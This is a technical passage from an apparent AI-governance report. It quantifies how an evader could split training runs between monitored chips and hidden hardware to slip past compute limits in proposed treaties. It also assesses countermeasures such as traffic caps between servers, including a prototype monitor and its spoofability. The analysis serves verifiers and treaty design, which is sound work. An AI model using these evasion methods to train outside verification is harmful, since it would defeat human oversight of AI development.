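An evader's ungoverned processors might be ordinary server CPUs, which nobody proposes to count but which are much slower than AI chips. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* gives the H100's peak speed as 1,979 trillion FLOP per second in 8-bit arithmetic, and MIRI's definition of a cluster uses about half that, 990 trillion, per chip.

CPU speeds vary widely. For example, a CPU might have 64 cores running at 2.5 billion cycles per second, each performing 64 operations per cycle in 32-bit arithmetic. Its peak would be about 10 trillion FLOP per second, roughly a hundredth of MIRI's figure for an H100. Some newer CPUs have built-in matrix units that narrow the gap in less precise arithmetic, but slow memory would keep many CPUs well below their peak.

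A run of 10²⁴ FLOP would occupy 32 H100s for a year at MIRI's speed, or about 3,100 of these CPUs at their peak. With the forward passes on governed chips, the backward passes would take 21 H100s or about 2,100 CPUs. The gain is 1.5 in both cases, but the governed chips look much more productive in the CPU case, where about eleven H100s running forward passes for a year would replace 1,000 CPUs. A verifier who looked only at the small amount of governed capacity could underestimate its value to the evader, although the remaining 2,100 CPUs would still limit the speed of the run.

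### Does the ceiling hold in practice?

Using slower ungoverned processors lengthens both the split run and the run without governed chips in the same proportion, so the gain changes only if the processors are unusually slow at one of the two passes. The gain in real time is at most 1 plus the ratio of the ungoverned processors' forward-pass time to their backward-pass time.

Measured times give ceilings close to 1.5. *LAYUP* (Fokam, Nieveler and colleagues, 2024), a paper about training on several devices at once, reports times for two image-recognition networks. ResNet-18 took 4.9 milliseconds for the forward pass and 10.2 for the backward pass, which gives a ceiling of 1.48. ResNet-50 took 16.6 and 29.9, which gives a ceiling of 1.56.

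Poor software lowers the maximum gain. On the phone described earlier, the backward pass took 78 per cent of each training step before the researchers fixed the defect, so even forward passes that took no time would have made training at most 1.28 times as fast. A gain far above 1.5 times would require processors that are much worse at forward passes than at backward passes, which is unlikely because both consist mainly of the same kind of matrix multiplication.

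Waiting also lowers the gain. If U is 300 and G is 3,000, and the ungoverned processors sit idle during each forward pass, the split run trains on 143 tokens per second instead of 150, for a gain of 1.43. The evader can avoid most of this loss by dividing each batch into small parts. While the ungoverned processors do the backward pass for one part, the governed chips run the forward pass for the next with the same weights, so the ungoverned processors wait only during the first forward pass of each batch.

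The evader could remove that last wait by starting the next batch's forward passes before the weight update is ready. *On the Convergence Theory of Pipeline Gradient-based Analog In-memory Training* (2024) analyses this method for a chain of devices that each hold some of a network's layers. All the devices stay busy, but each layer's forward pass uses older weights than its backward pass, and the lag is longest for the earliest layers.

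Out-of-date weights can reduce how much a model learns from each token, though perhaps only slightly. The method in *LAYUP* lets forward passes run on partly updated weights, and it finished training up to 32 per cent sooner than the standard method. *LAYUP* reports tests on at most eight GPUs and on models of up to 1.6 billion weights, so the method's value for a large hidden cluster is uncertain. An evader could use the same method on ungoverned processors alone, in which case it would not increase the gain from governed chips.

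Time spent combining gradients reduces the gain further, because a split run doesn't shorten it. Suppose that ungoverned processors working alone spend one unit of time on the forward pass, two on the backward pass and one on combining gradients. Moving the forward pass to governed chips removes one of these four units, so the gain is 1.33. A network of scattered sites with slow connections would gain even less.

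The gain can exceed 1.5 when the ungoverned processors are short of memory. Processors that can't store all their activations lose time recomputing them when they train alone. If transfers took no time, a split run could avoid this by fetching each layer's activations from the governed chips just before using them. The ceiling of 1.5 therefore applies to ungoverned processors with enough memory to train alone without recomputing activations.

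### When a gain of 1.5 matters

For a verifier, a gain of 1.5 is equivalent to the evader having 50 per cent more ungoverned hardware. A hidden stock of 5 per cent trains as fast in a split run as a stock of 7.5 per cent would alone. Whether that matters depends on how close the hidden hardware is, on its own, to exceeding a training limit in the time available.

*How to Catch a GPU* compares the limits in several proposals, including the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, *A Narrow Path* by Andrea Miotti and colleagues, and *Keep the Future Human* by Anthony Aguirre. All three set a size below which a cluster needs no licence or monitoring. The table shows how long the largest such cluster would take to reach each proposal's limits if it ran at full permitted speed throughout.

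| Proposal | Largest unregulated cluster | Limit on training | Cluster alone | Split run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 16 H100s | 10²⁴ FLOP (ban) | 2 years | 16 months |
| *A Narrow Path* | 10¹⁷ FLOP per second | 10²⁵ FLOP (licence) | 3.2 years | 2.1 years |
| *A Narrow Path* | 10¹⁷ FLOP per second | 10²⁷ FLOP (ban) | 317 years | 211 years |
| *Keep the Future Human* | 10¹⁸ FLOP per second | 10²⁵ FLOP (licence) | 116 days | 77 days |
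| *Keep the Future Human* | 10¹⁸ FLOP per second | 10²⁷ FLOP (ban) | 32 years | 21 years |

The gain matters most for limits that an unregulated cluster would take a few years to reach, such as the draft treaty's ban. It hardly matters for limits that the cluster would need centuries to reach, or would pass in a few months anyway. The treaty's drafters could compensate for the gain by lowering the cluster limit by a third.

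If an evader had a large hidden stock of chips, the gain would not matter under a low limit. Epoch AI's figures imply a world stock of about 22 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. At MIRI's speed per chip, and with perfect connections between chips, 0.1 per cent of that stock (22,000) would reach 10²⁴ FLOP in about 13 hours, or in under nine hours in a split run. The treaty would have failed in either case. For a limit of 10²⁷ FLOP, the same chips would need about seventeen and a half months on their own and just under a year in a split run, a difference that could decide whether inspectors find them in time.

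The verifier's uncertainty about the hidden stock is usually larger than the gain. Epoch AI's interval for smuggled chips spans a factor of more than five, and the AI Futures Project's range for a diverted stock spans a factor of fourteen. Halving the hidden stock would slow an evader more than stopping every split run. Progress in training methods can also outweigh the gain. If the computation needed for a given capability halved every year, a gain of 1.5 would equal about seven months of progress.

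Long agreements are more vulnerable to this evasion, because a small gain can build up over many years. The AI Futures Project calculates that a country which hid 1.5 per cent of computing power would need more than a decade to build an AI that could give it a decisive advantage, and Plan A relies on that time. If pretraining took half of the hidden project's computing power and governed chips sped up nothing else, a 1.5-fold speedup in pretraining would shorten ten years to a little over eight. Speeding up reinforcement learning, where generating text takes up much of the work, could shorten it further.

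## How activation recomputation changes the sum

The ceiling of 1.5 assumes that the ungoverned processors have every activation ready when the backward pass needs it. Storing them all takes a lot of memory, so developers often use activation recomputation, also called gradient checkpointing. In a split run, sending the activations to the ungoverned processors takes bandwidth, and repeating the forward pass there uses up some or all of the gain.

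### Repeating the forward pass to save memory

In the two-weight network described earlier, the forward pass produced an activation of 6, which the backward pass needed. A computer that had discarded the 6 could recompute it with one extra multiplication, 3 times 2.

Chen, Xu and colleagues turned this idea into a general method for neural networks in *Training Deep Nets with Sublinear Memory Cost* (2016). They credit the idea to earlier work on automatic differentiation, where Griewank and Walther had published a checkpointing algorithm in 2000.

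Suppose a network has 100 equal layers, divided into ten segments of ten. During the forward pass, the computer stores only the output of each segment and discards the other activations. The backward pass begins with the last segment. The computer runs its ten layers forward again from the stored output of the ninth segment, this time keeping their activations, and then works back through them to compute their gradients. It discards those activations and does the same for the ninth segment, and so on to the first. At any moment it holds about ten segment outputs and ten layers' activations, or about 20 layers' worth instead of 100.

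With n layers in k segments, the memory needed is proportional to n/k + k, which is smallest when k is the square root of n. Every layer runs forward twice, which adds one forward pass. If B is 2, the work per token rises from three forward units to four. Chen and colleagues tested the method on image networks with an Nvidia Titan X graphics card. It reduced the memory for a 1,000-layer network from 48 to 7 gigabytes, and training took about 30 per cent longer, close to the predicted third. Applying the method again inside each segment saves more memory but repeats the forward pass more often. In the extreme case, memory grows only with the logarithm of the number of layers, and forward computation grows by a similar factor.

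Chen and colleagues also suggested keeping results that are expensive to compute and discarding cheap ones. Korthikanti, Casper and colleagues (2022), in *Reducing Activation Recomputation in Large Transformer Models*, worked this out for language models. They first calculated how much memory the activations of one transformer layer take up, in bytes:

sbh × (34 + 5as/h)

As in the earlier count of attention, s is the length of a passage and h is the number of values per token. b is the number of passages processed together, and a is the number of attention heads (separate attention calculations that run side by side). Most values take two bytes. The 34 consists of 11 for the attention block, 19 for the feed-forward block that follows it, and 4 for the steps that rescale values between them. The other term comes from the tables of attention scores, which have an entry for every pair of tokens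 in every head.

For GPT-3, a is 96, s is 2,048 and h is 12,288, so 5as/h is 80. The attention tables therefore take up 80 parts in 114, or 70 per cent, of the memory, but rebuilding them takes few operations. Korthikanti and colleagues discarded only those tables and recomputed them in the backward pass. This selective recomputation adds 2.7 per cent to GPT-3's FLOP count. Full recomputation, which keeps only the input of each layer, adds a third but needs 2sbh bytes per layer, less than 2 per cent of the original memory.

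On Nvidia A100 chips, Korthikanti and colleagues measured 7.7 milliseconds for the forward pass and 11.9 for the backward pass through one layer of a model with 22 billion weights. Full recomputation lengthened the backward pass to 19.5 milliseconds and raised the total by 39 per cent, while selective recomputation raised the total by 7 per cent. They say full recomputation added more than the expected 33 per cent because their software had already shortened the ordinary backward pass by overlapping some of its communication with computation.

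### What developers do now

The attention tables matter less than they did in 2022 because FlashAttention, a widely used routine, computes attention in small blocks and never stores the full tables. *Code generation and runtime techniques for enabling data-efficient deep learning training* (2024) reports that, with FlashAttention, recomputing attention selectively has a negligible effect on peak activation memory. The 34 term remains, and activations are still often the largest item in memory.

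*Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* (2026), a technical report by Nvidia, gives figures for training DeepSeek-V3 on 256 GPUs. Each GPU would need 199.5 gigabytes of memory, including 131 for activations, but an H100 has only 80. Full recomputation would add about 33 per cent to the computation and, in a mixture-of-experts model, repeat the traffic that carries tokens to their experts. Nvidia's software instead repeats a few steps that have large outputs, which saves 42.4 gigabytes per GPU for less than 5 per cent more computation. Most of that saving, 30.4 gigabytes, comes from one step in DeepSeek's attention that expands compressed values.

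The *A.X K1 Technical Report* (2026) says that full recomputation slowed training of the A.X K1 language model by several tens of per cent in early tests, and that its developers chose a selective version. The developers of the Ling 2.0 models, the largest of which has a trillion weights, used full recomputation. *Every Activation Boosted* (2025) reports that it took up 25 per cent of the compute, since the extra forward pass is one unit out of four. Nvidia's figure of 33 per cent measures the same extra pass against the original three units. The Ling developers then made training 7 to 10 per cent faster by skipping part of the repeated work in each expert.

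Developers can also move activations to the memory of the server's CPU and fetch them back for the backward pass. For DeepSeek-V3, doing this with Nvidia's software reduced memory per GPU from 169 to 151 gigabytes and speed by 1.6 per cent. *BaGuaLu-2* (2026), which describes a system for training on more than 10,000 GPUs, recommends moving the results of heavy computations and recomputing those of light ones. The developers of Olmo-core, an open training program, tried moving activations but gave it up because the link between the GPU and the rest of the server could not carry them out and back fast enough, according to *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (2026).

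### The gain when activations are missing

The calculation of the gain accounts for recomputation with two quantities, r0 and r. The first, r0, is the share of the forward pass that the ungoverned processors repeat when they do the whole run alone. The second, r, is the share they repeat in a split run because they have not received the activations. Full recomputation makes r0 equal to 1. Selective recomputation makes r0 about 0.08 in the GPT-3 example and less than 0.15 in Nvidia's current software, where it adds less than 5 per cent to a training step equivalent to three forward passes.

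Training alone takes 1 + B + r0 forward units per token, so ungoverned processors with speed U train on U/(1 + B + r0) tokens per second. In a split run they spend B + r units per token and train on U/(B + r) tokens per second, provided that the governed chips keep up. The gain is

(1 + B + r0)/(B + r)

When r and r0 are zero, the formula gives the ceiling of (1 + B)/B for ordinary pretraining. It does not cover whether a law would count the repeated operations towards its limit.

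The table gives the gain when B is 2 and the gain based on the times Korthikanti and colleagues measured for one layer. Both are calculated as if transfers took no time.

| Ungoverned processors alone | Ungoverned processors in the split run | r0 | r | Gain if B = 2 | Gain from measured times |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Store all activations | Receive all activations | 0 | 0 | 1.5 | 1.65 |
| Store all activations | Repeat the forward pass | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1.01 |
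| Recompute activations | Receive each layer's input and repeat the forward pass | 1 | 1 | 1.33 | 1.39 |
| Recompute activations | Receive all activations | 1 | 0 | 2 | 2.29 |

The measured gains are higher because the backward pass in that test took only about 1.5 times as long as the forward pass.

An evader whose ungoverned processors have ample memory but a poor connection to the governed chips would likely see a gain of 1. A rack of server CPUs, which usually have far more memory than accelerators, would fit this description. Working alone, the CPUs would run one forward pass, store the activations and run one backward pass, for three units per token. In a split run without the activations from the governed chips, the CPUs would have to run the same two passes, so the governed chips' forward pass would save them no work.

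If the ungoverned processors are short of memory and use full recomputation, they run the forward pass twice when they work alone. They store only each layer's input during the first pass, then recompute the other activations as the backward pass reaches each layer. Governed chips can run the first pass and send the layer inputs to the ungoverned processors, which reduces the ungoverned work from four units to three, a gain of 1.33.

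The gain of 2 arises when the same memory-poor processors receive every activation just before they need it. The governed chips then save them both forward passes, so they run only the backward pass. An even poorer processor, which would otherwise have to repeat the forward pass three times, would gain a factor of 3. But such hardware is very slow to begin with, and few evaders skilled enough to run a split would need to use it so inefficiently. A competent developer can keep r0 near 0.1 with selective recomputation and CPU memory, and would then gain a factor of 1.55 from receiving all the activations or 1.03 from receiving only the layer inputs. For pretraining, a verifier can therefore treat 1.5 as roughly the ceiling unless it knows that the hidden hardware has very little memory.

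If no data crosses from the governed chips, the ungoverned processors have to start from the text and do all the work they would have done alone, so the gain is 1 however much memory they have. The gain therefore depends on how much data the evader can move off the governed chips.

### What it takes to move the activations

Dividing the formula by the number of tokens leaves 34h bytes per token for each layer. For a model of GPT-3's size, where h is 12,288, that is about 418 kilobytes per token for each layer and 40.1 megabytes per token for all 96 layers. This leaves out the attention tables, which is reasonable for software that never stores them. Including them would bring the total to about 134 megabytes. The layer inputs alone take 2h bytes per token for each layer, or 2.36 megabytes per token over the whole model. The 34 is approximate for current models, whose layers are somewhat different.

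Korthikanti and colleagues also report training speed, which can be used to convert these volumes into data rates. Their model with 175 billion weights trained on 64 passages of 2,048 tokens every 13.75 seconds using 64 A100s, or about 149 tokens per second per A100. An A100 doing only backward passes could handle about 220 tokens per second and would need about 9 gigabytes of activations per second. If it received only the layer inputs and repeated the forward pass, it would do three units of work per token instead of two, so it would handle about 150 tokens per second and need about 350 megabytes per second.

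Text inference needs very little bandwidth by comparison. *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* (Sarbakysh and Moskvin, 2026) allows two bytes for each token that enters or leaves a server, and *Traffic Shaping for Workload Classification*, a design brief from the verification technology company Lucid Computing, allows four. Sarbakysh and Moskvin put the speed of a recent chip running DeepSeek-R1 at no more than 10,000 tokens per second, or 20 kilobytes per second at two bytes per token.

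| What crosses the connection | Per token | For one accelerator |
|---|---|---|
| All activations | 40 MB | 9 GB per second |
| Layer inputs only | 2.4 MB | 350 MB per second |
| Text going in and out of inference | 2 to 4 bytes | up to 20 kB per second |

Sending all the activations takes 10 to 20 million times as many bytes per token as text inference does, and sending only the layer inputs takes about a million times as many. A link of 25 gigabits per second, the kind assumed earlier for combining gradients, would carry enough activations for about a third of one A100. A hidden site of 500 A100s would need to receive 4.4 terabytes per second from the declared data centre, or about 175 gigabytes per second if it received only the layer inputs.

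An evader could compress the data, but not by enough to close the gap. Storing activations in 8 bits instead of 16 halves the volume. Lucid Computing considers a fourfold reduction, which would leave 10 megabytes per token, but notes that published results for such strong compression come from fine-tuning models of up to 1.5 billion weights. Nobody has shown that it works for frontier pretraining. The evader could also send fewer layer inputs, say one for every ten layers, as in the method of Chen and colleagues. That would take about 250 kilobytes per token, still more than 60,000 times the volume of text, and would help only processors short of memory.

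Methods that let distant machines combine their gradients less often do not solve this problem either. They work because a hidden site can process many batches before sharing anything, but activations differ for every token, so the traffic grows with every token the evader trains on.

### Capping the connection between servers

A verifier could use this gap by capping the traffic between groups of governed chips, as in RAND's Fixed Set. Sarbakysh and Moskvin published a working prototype in July 2026. They built it through a research training programme, supervised by Aaron Scher of MIRI, the lead author of the draft treaty.

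The cluster had two servers, each with two A100s, connected by 100-gigabit-per-second Ethernet. A small program on each server counted the bytes and packets the server sent and received and passed the totals to a central database, which raised an alert when traffic crossed a threshold. The verifier would supply this software and agree on the threshold with the chips' owner, who would have to vouch that the program monitored every connection and that nobody had altered its reports.

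Sarbakysh and Moskvin then ran training and inference and compared the traffic. Training two language models, one dense and one a mixture of experts, produced between 1 and 3 gigabytes per second between the servers. Text inference averaged around 10 kilobytes per second. Image generation produced the most inference traffic, with bursts of about 700 kilobytes per second, while video generation sent less because each clip took a long time to compute. They set a limit of 1 megabyte per second, with a further alert for more than 2 gigabytes in an hour.

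They also tried to evade their own monitor with DiLoCo, a training method in which machines share their progress only occasionally. With one exchange every 500 steps, total traffic over the run fell from more than 10 terabytes to about 100 gigabytes. The exchanges still appeared as spikes of 150 to 200 megabytes per second, and the monitor detected them.

They did not test a split run, but its transfer times can be estimated from the volumes above. At 1 megabyte per second, the activations for one token would take 40 seconds to leave a server, and the layer inputs would take 2.4 seconds. The hourly allowance of 2 gigabytes would cover the activations of about 50 tokens.

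An evader could use the allowances of many governed servers at once, but this would add little. Suppose a developer has 500 hidden A100s and 9,600 governed ones in servers of eight. If each of the 1,200 servers sent out 1 megabyte per second, the total of 1.2 gigabytes per second would be enough for the activations of 30 tokens per second, or the layer inputs of about 510. The hidden chips could train on about 74,500 tokens per second without any help, so the gain would be below 1.01 either way. Using every server's allowance would also leave no room for real customers' traffic.

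The cap also limits traffic to the governed chips, which need the new weights after every update. A model with 175 billion weights takes up 350 gigabytes in 16-bit arithmetic. Sending the weights to a server at 1 megabyte per second would take four days, so the transfers for a run of only 1,000 updates would take eleven years. A cap this tight therefore reduces the gain in pretraining to 1.

The prototype relies on the honesty of the chips' owner. Sarbakysh and Moskvin call it "trivially spoofable" because their software runs on the owner's machines and the owner controls everything it reports. A real system would need limits built into network hardware that the verifier can inspect. The counters also sampled traffic only every 15 seconds, and the monitor covered only the connections that the experiments used. Results from a four-chip cluster are weak evidence about production systems, which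 often spread one model over dozens of GPUs. By the prototype's figures, a group of 72 modern GPUs serving text at full speed would need about 1.4 megabytes per second, so the limit would have to rise with the size of the group. Loading a model at the start of legitimate inference also exceeds the limit, and the verifier would need to allow this without letting an evader load new weights after every update.

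Sarbakysh and Moskvin also acknowledge that the method relies on how developers pretrain models today. They did not test reinforcement learning, which consists largely of inference, or LoRA, which trains few weights and so produces little gradient traffic.

Lucid Computing proposes a related system called traffic shaping. It would group governed chips into pods of 72 GPUs, just large enough to run the biggest permitted model. Each pod could exchange at most 1 gigabit (125 megabytes) per second with the outside, and a router would assign requests to pods at random, so that pods could not easily pass work to each other. The company claims that training a model ten times the size of today's largest would take at least 350 times as long under these limits. This is a vendor's estimate for a system it has not yet built or tested against attackers, and the company says that Claude, an AI model,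 generated the analysis behind it.

The cap is 125 times as high as the prototype's, mainly to leave room for customers who send images. In the example of 9,600 governed and 500 hidden A100s, it would let through activations for about 420 tokens per second, under 1 per cent of what the hidden chips can handle. It would let through layer inputs for about 7,000 tokens per second, a gain of at most 1.03 if the hidden chips were short of memory. Sending inputs only for every tenth layer could bring the gain close to the full 1.33, but the new weights would take 47 minutes to reach each pod after every update, while the hidden chips alone could train on a batch of 4 million tokens in less than a minute.

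A pod of this size also lets an evader train without splitting the run. Lucid Computing excludes from its claims any model that fits inside one pod, and a model of GPT-3's size would fit easily, gradients included. At the company's own estimate of a pod's training speed, 2.88 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per second, a single pod could reach the draft treaty's ban threshold of 10²⁴ FLOP in 40 days without sending any activations or gradients outside.

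## Training in which backward passes are a small share or absent

The ceiling is 1.5 because the backward pass takes two thirds of the operations in pretraining and stays on the ungoverned processors. Some kinds of training involve much more forward computation for each backward pass, and a few experimental methods have no backward pass. An evader could move a larger share of that work to governed chips, often without transferring activations.

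### The gain in reinforcement learning

Developers use reinforcement learning after pretraining, mainly to improve a model's reasoning. The model writes several answers to a problem, called rollouts, and a program or another model scores them. The computer then runs forward and backward passes over the rollouts and adjusts the weights so that high-scoring answers become more likely. The updated model then writes the next rollouts.

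Writing rollouts is inference, so governed chips could do it. This takes k forward units for each token the model learns from. k is about 1 if the model learns once from every token it writes, and about 4 if it writes four rollouts for each one it learns from. Scoring can add more forward passes. In a 2025 essay written with Google DeepMind staff, Epoch AI noted that developers might generate millions of answers just to train the scoring model.

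Ungoverned processors working alone spend 1 + B forward units per token on learning and k on generation. Suppose instead that governed chips write all the rollouts, and the ungoverned processors do all the learning, including its forward pass. If the governed chips keep up, the gain is

(1 + B + k)/(1 + B)

When B is 2, this is 1 + k/3, which grows with k until the governed chips run out of capacity.

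Suppose k is 12 and the developer has 95 units of governed capacity and 5 units of ungoverned capacity. Open training on all the hardware would take 15 units per token and process 6.67 tokens per second. The ungoverned processors alone would process 0.33 tokens per second, or 1.67 if the governed chips did the generation. That is a gain of 5, but the run would be a quarter as fast as open training. If k were 57, the gain would be 20 and the run would be as fast as open training, with every governed chip generating rollouts.

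| k | Gain | Slowdown with 5% ungoverned | Governed capacity in use | Slowdown with 0.1% ungoverned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.33 | 15 times | 1.8% | 750 times |
| 4 | 2.33 | 8.6 times | 7% | 429 times |
| 12 | 5 | 4 times | 21% | 200 times |
| 57 | 20 | none | 100% | 50 times |

Rollouts take up 2 to 4 bytes per token, while the activations of a model the size of GPT-3 take up 40 megabytes per token. A traffic cap that allows a chatbot's answers would therefore also allow rollouts. Moving the forward pass of learning to the governed chips as well would raise the gain at k = 12 from 5 to 7.5, but the evader would then have to send the activations to the ungoverned processors.

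Delivering new weights to the governed chips would be harder, as in pretraining. *MOLT* (2026), which describes software for reinforcement learning, reports a run that updated a model with 1.5 billion weights 12,000 times in 68.55 hours. Those weights take up 3 gigabytes in 16-bit arithmetic. Under the cap of 1 megabyte per second in Sarbakysh and Moskvin's prototype, each delivery to a server would take 50 minutes, and all 12,000 would take almost fourteen months. Under Lucid Computing's cap of 125 megabytes per second, they would take about 80 hours, slightly longer than the run. For a model with 70 billion weights, the same number of deliveries would take about five months even under Lucid Computing's cap. A run that updated its weights less often would lose less time.

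Generation need not stop to wait for new weights. The 68.55-hour run used asynchronous training, in which generation and learning overlap and some rollouts come from slightly old weights. Synchronous training took 164.77 hours for the same number of updates. After 6,000 updates, average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks was 48.80 per cent for asynchronous training and 48.91 per cent for synchronous.

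### What developers disclose

The most detailed figures come from *Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on an open language model from the Allen Institute for AI. Reinforcement learning for its 32-billion-weight reasoning model used 20 servers of H100s for generation and 8 for learning. The rollouts averaged more than 10,000 tokens, and the learning servers sat idle 75 per cent of the time waiting for them. The report estimates that generation accounted for about five times as much GPU use as learning. The server counts give a ratio of 2.5, and counting only the learning servers' busy time gives 10, so the estimate depends heavily on how one treats idle chips. The report gives a ratio of about 14 for another run.

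Other systems split their chips more evenly. *MOLT* compares two software packages on a 30-billion-weight mixture-of-experts model, with eight H100s generating and eight learning in each case. *Part II* (2025), a paper on the ROLL training system, splits chips one to one by default, for answers that average 2,000 or 11,000 tokens depending on the model. These splits may reflect convenience more than the amount of work involved.

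*AREAL-DTA* (2026) tests different splits of eight GPUs between generation and learning. An existing system did best with two GPUs for generation and six for learning. The paper's own system, which speeds up learning by not repeating computation on text that several rollouts share, did best with five for generation and three for learning. Generation's share of the GPUs rises when learning gets faster and falls when generation does.

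If the ungoverned processors are the same kind of chip, the gain is 1 plus the ratio of generation time to learning time:

| Run | Generation time per unit of learning time | Gain | Slowdown with 5% ungoverned |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Olmo 3*, second run | 14 | 15 | 1.3 times |
| *Olmo 3*, 32 billion weights | 5 | 6 | 3.3 times |
| *AREAL-DTA*, new system | 1.7 | 2.7 | 7.5 times |
| *MOLT* and *Part II* | 1 | 2 | 10 times |
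| *AREAL-DTA*, older system | 0.33 | 1.33 | 15 times |

None of these is a frontier run at a large company, and the table treats chips assigned to a task as if they were always busy. Even so, the spread shows that an evader's gain could be anywhere from less than the pretraining ceiling to ten times that ceiling, depending on answer length and software quality.

### Chip time and operations

The ratios in the table measure chip time, while k counts operations, and the two can differ by more than a factor of ten. A chip training on a finished answer processes all the tokens at once, which keeps its arithmetic units busy. A chip generating an answer produces one token at a time and has to read the model's weights from memory for each, so its arithmetic units spend much of their time waiting. *Inference-Native Zeroth-Order Optimization for LLMs* (2026) makes the same distinction between scoring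 existing text and generating new text.

A chip can generate many answers at once, so that each reading of the weights serves all of them. In *Not All Rollouts are Useful*, Xu, Savani and colleagues (2025) found that on eight A100s, with a model of 3 billion weights, the time per token fell by a factor of 21 as the number of answers per GPU rose from 8 to 512. Some of this saving is lost when answers differ in length. *Olmo 3* reports an average of 14,628 tokens against a maximum of 32,000, so up to 54 per cent of the computation would have been wasted if each batch had waited for its longest answer.

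If the *Olmo 3* run with a ratio of 5 learned once from each token, k would be about 1 in operations, and generation would take a third as many operations as learning. If generation nevertheless took five times as much chip time, the generating chips performed operations at about a fifteenth of the learning chips' speed.

To estimate how long an evader would take, a verifier should use the gain in chip time, which is 6 for this run. The gain in operations is only 1.33 and would badly understate the threat, though operations are the right measure for checking a FLOP limit or a tally of what governed chips did. The chip-time gain depends on the ungoverned hardware. Processors whose memory is fast relative to their arithmetic speed lose less time when generating, so an evader that owned them would gain less from handing generation to governed chips.

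### Learning from a selection of rollouts

*Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* argues that, because generating rollouts takes much more computing power than learning from them, a developer could keep training at similar efficiency by using 95 per cent of its computing power to generate rollouts under verification and 5 per cent to learn in secret. Its author spent about a week on the question and expects existing verification proposals to make this harder. He thinks proof that declared work accounts for more than 95 per cent of computation would probably make such training impractical.

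A split of 95 to 5 between generation and learning avoids a slowdown only if generation takes 19 times as much chip time as learning. The highest ratio in the disclosed runs is 14. To reach 19, the post assumes that the developer learns only from the most informative 5 per cent of rollouts and that this works about as well as learning from all of them.

Xu and colleagues tested a milder version, which generates many answers to each problem and keeps those with the highest and lowest scores, so the model sees both clear successes and clear failures. With models of 3 to 7 billion weights on mathematics and chemistry questions, it reached the ordinary method's best accuracy at least 1.7 times faster. Keeping only the best answers worked worse, because the model had no failures to learn from.

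In these main tests the model learned from one rollout in four. In a separate test with 64 rollouts per problem, results changed little until the model learned from four or fewer (one in 16). Xu and colleagues call one in 16 viable when resources are short but recommend between one in two and one in four. According to the post, the same results mean that performance starts to fall at one in 16. The assumed one in 20 is therefore just beyond the range the evidence supports. Xu and colleagues limit their claims to one learning method, GRPO, on tasks where a program can check the answer. Results may differ for open-ended conversation.

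Selection also makes the gain formula overstate the evader's advantage. The formula compares the split run with the same training on ungoverned processors alone, but an evader without governed chips would have no reason to generate 16 rollouts and discard 15. It would learn from nearly all of them, at about four forward units per token in operations. A split run needs three units per token, so if training on selected rollouts is v times as effective as training on ordinary ones, the gain over this alternative is 4v/3. The 1.7-fold speedup suggests that v is very roughly 1.7 and the gain about 2.3, which matches the formula's result for k = 4. The formula gives 6.3 for k = 16, but the tests provide no evidence that keeping one rollout in 16 makes each one much more useful for training than keeping one in four. The very large gains come from slow generation, and selection adds less.

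### How much a whole project gains

A gain in reinforcement learning speeds up only that part of a project. Epoch AI estimates that the reinforcement learning of DeepSeek-R1-Zero, an early Chinese reasoning model, took a fifth as much computation as its base model's pretraining. If an evader repeated both stages and sped up reinforcement learning fivefold but pretraining not at all, the whole project would run only 1.15 times as fast.

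That share has probably changed. In 2025 Epoch AI estimated that computation for reasoning training was growing about tenfold every three to five months, compared with four- to fivefold a year for pretraining, and thought it could soon be the larger part of training. The ten-year hidden project that spends half its computing power on pretraining would take six years with a gain of 5 in the other half, and about four years and four months if pretraining also had the full gain of 1.5. An agreement that relies on a hidden project taking a decade would therefore be much weaker than it looks.

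An evader that already has a strong model could skip pretraining and use the whole gain for further training, which the draft treaty would ban at 10²³ FLOP or more.

### Synthetic data and distillation

Developers also use synthetic data generation, in which an existing model (the teacher) writes text to train a new one (the student). Writing the text is inference with a finished model, so governed chips could do it under a rule that permits such use. The text is as easy to move as rollouts. Because the teacher's weights never change, a cap on traffic into the governed chips would not slow the run as it would in reinforcement learning.

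The same formula gives the gain, with the teacher's computation in place of k. According to Epoch AI, generating the synthetic data for Microsoft's phi-4 took computation equal to about 25 per cent of the model's pretraining budget, and phi-4 is an extreme case. If training the student takes three forward units per token, generating the data adds about 0.75, and moving that generation to governed chips gives a gain of 1.25. The student's training still needs all its forward and backward passes.

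Distillation trains the student to match the teacher's whole table of probabilities for the next token, which gives the student more information than a single correct token does. The teacher only scores existing text, so its chip time stays close to the time estimated from its operation count. If the teacher is ten times as large as the student, its forward pass takes as much computation as ten of the student's, and the formula gives a gain of (3 + 10)/3, or 4.3. Distillation moves more data than synthetic data generation does. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and two bytes for each score, the full table takes 200 kilobytes per token of text, about 50,000 times as much as the text itself but a two-hundredth as much as the activations. Keeping only the highest scores would shrink the table.

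That gain of 4.3 is also relative to running a large teacher on scarce hidden hardware, which an evader on its own would be unlikely to do. The real benefit is that the student needs less training. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97 per cent of the capabilities of Google's BERT with 40 per cent fewer weights, and Epoch AI says training it took 3 per cent of the computation used to train BERT. The method is also used for large models, as when Meta trained its smaller Llama 4 models with the help of a much larger one.

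An evader could save far more hidden computation in such a run than the pretraining ceiling allows, but the student ends up slightly less capable than a teacher that the evader could already use on governed chips. The evader would gain a smaller model that runs outside the monitoring, which matters more for an agreement that controls what people do with models than for one meant to prevent more capable models.

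Rules for counting training computation treat this work inconsistently. The EU AI Act includes synthetic data generation in a model's total, while the Biden administration's executive order on AI, which is no longer in force, left it out. For distillation, Epoch AI found that current policies typically count only the student model's training run.

### Estimating a gradient without a backward pass

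Zeroth-order methods estimate the gradient from forward passes alone. The computer nudges all the weights in a random direction, measures the loss, then nudges them the opposite way and measures it again. Dividing the difference in loss by the distance between the two points gives the slope in that direction. Multiplying the direction by the slope gives a rough estimate of the gradient.

In the two-weight network described earlier, the gradients were −6 and −24. Raising both weights together changes the loss at a rate of −30, so the estimate is −30 for each weight, which is far off. Raising the first weight while lowering the second changes the loss at a rate of 18, so the estimates are 18 and −18. Averaging the two sets of estimates gives −6 and −24, the true gradients. This required two directions, at two forward passes each, because there were two unknown gradients and each direction gives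 only one number.

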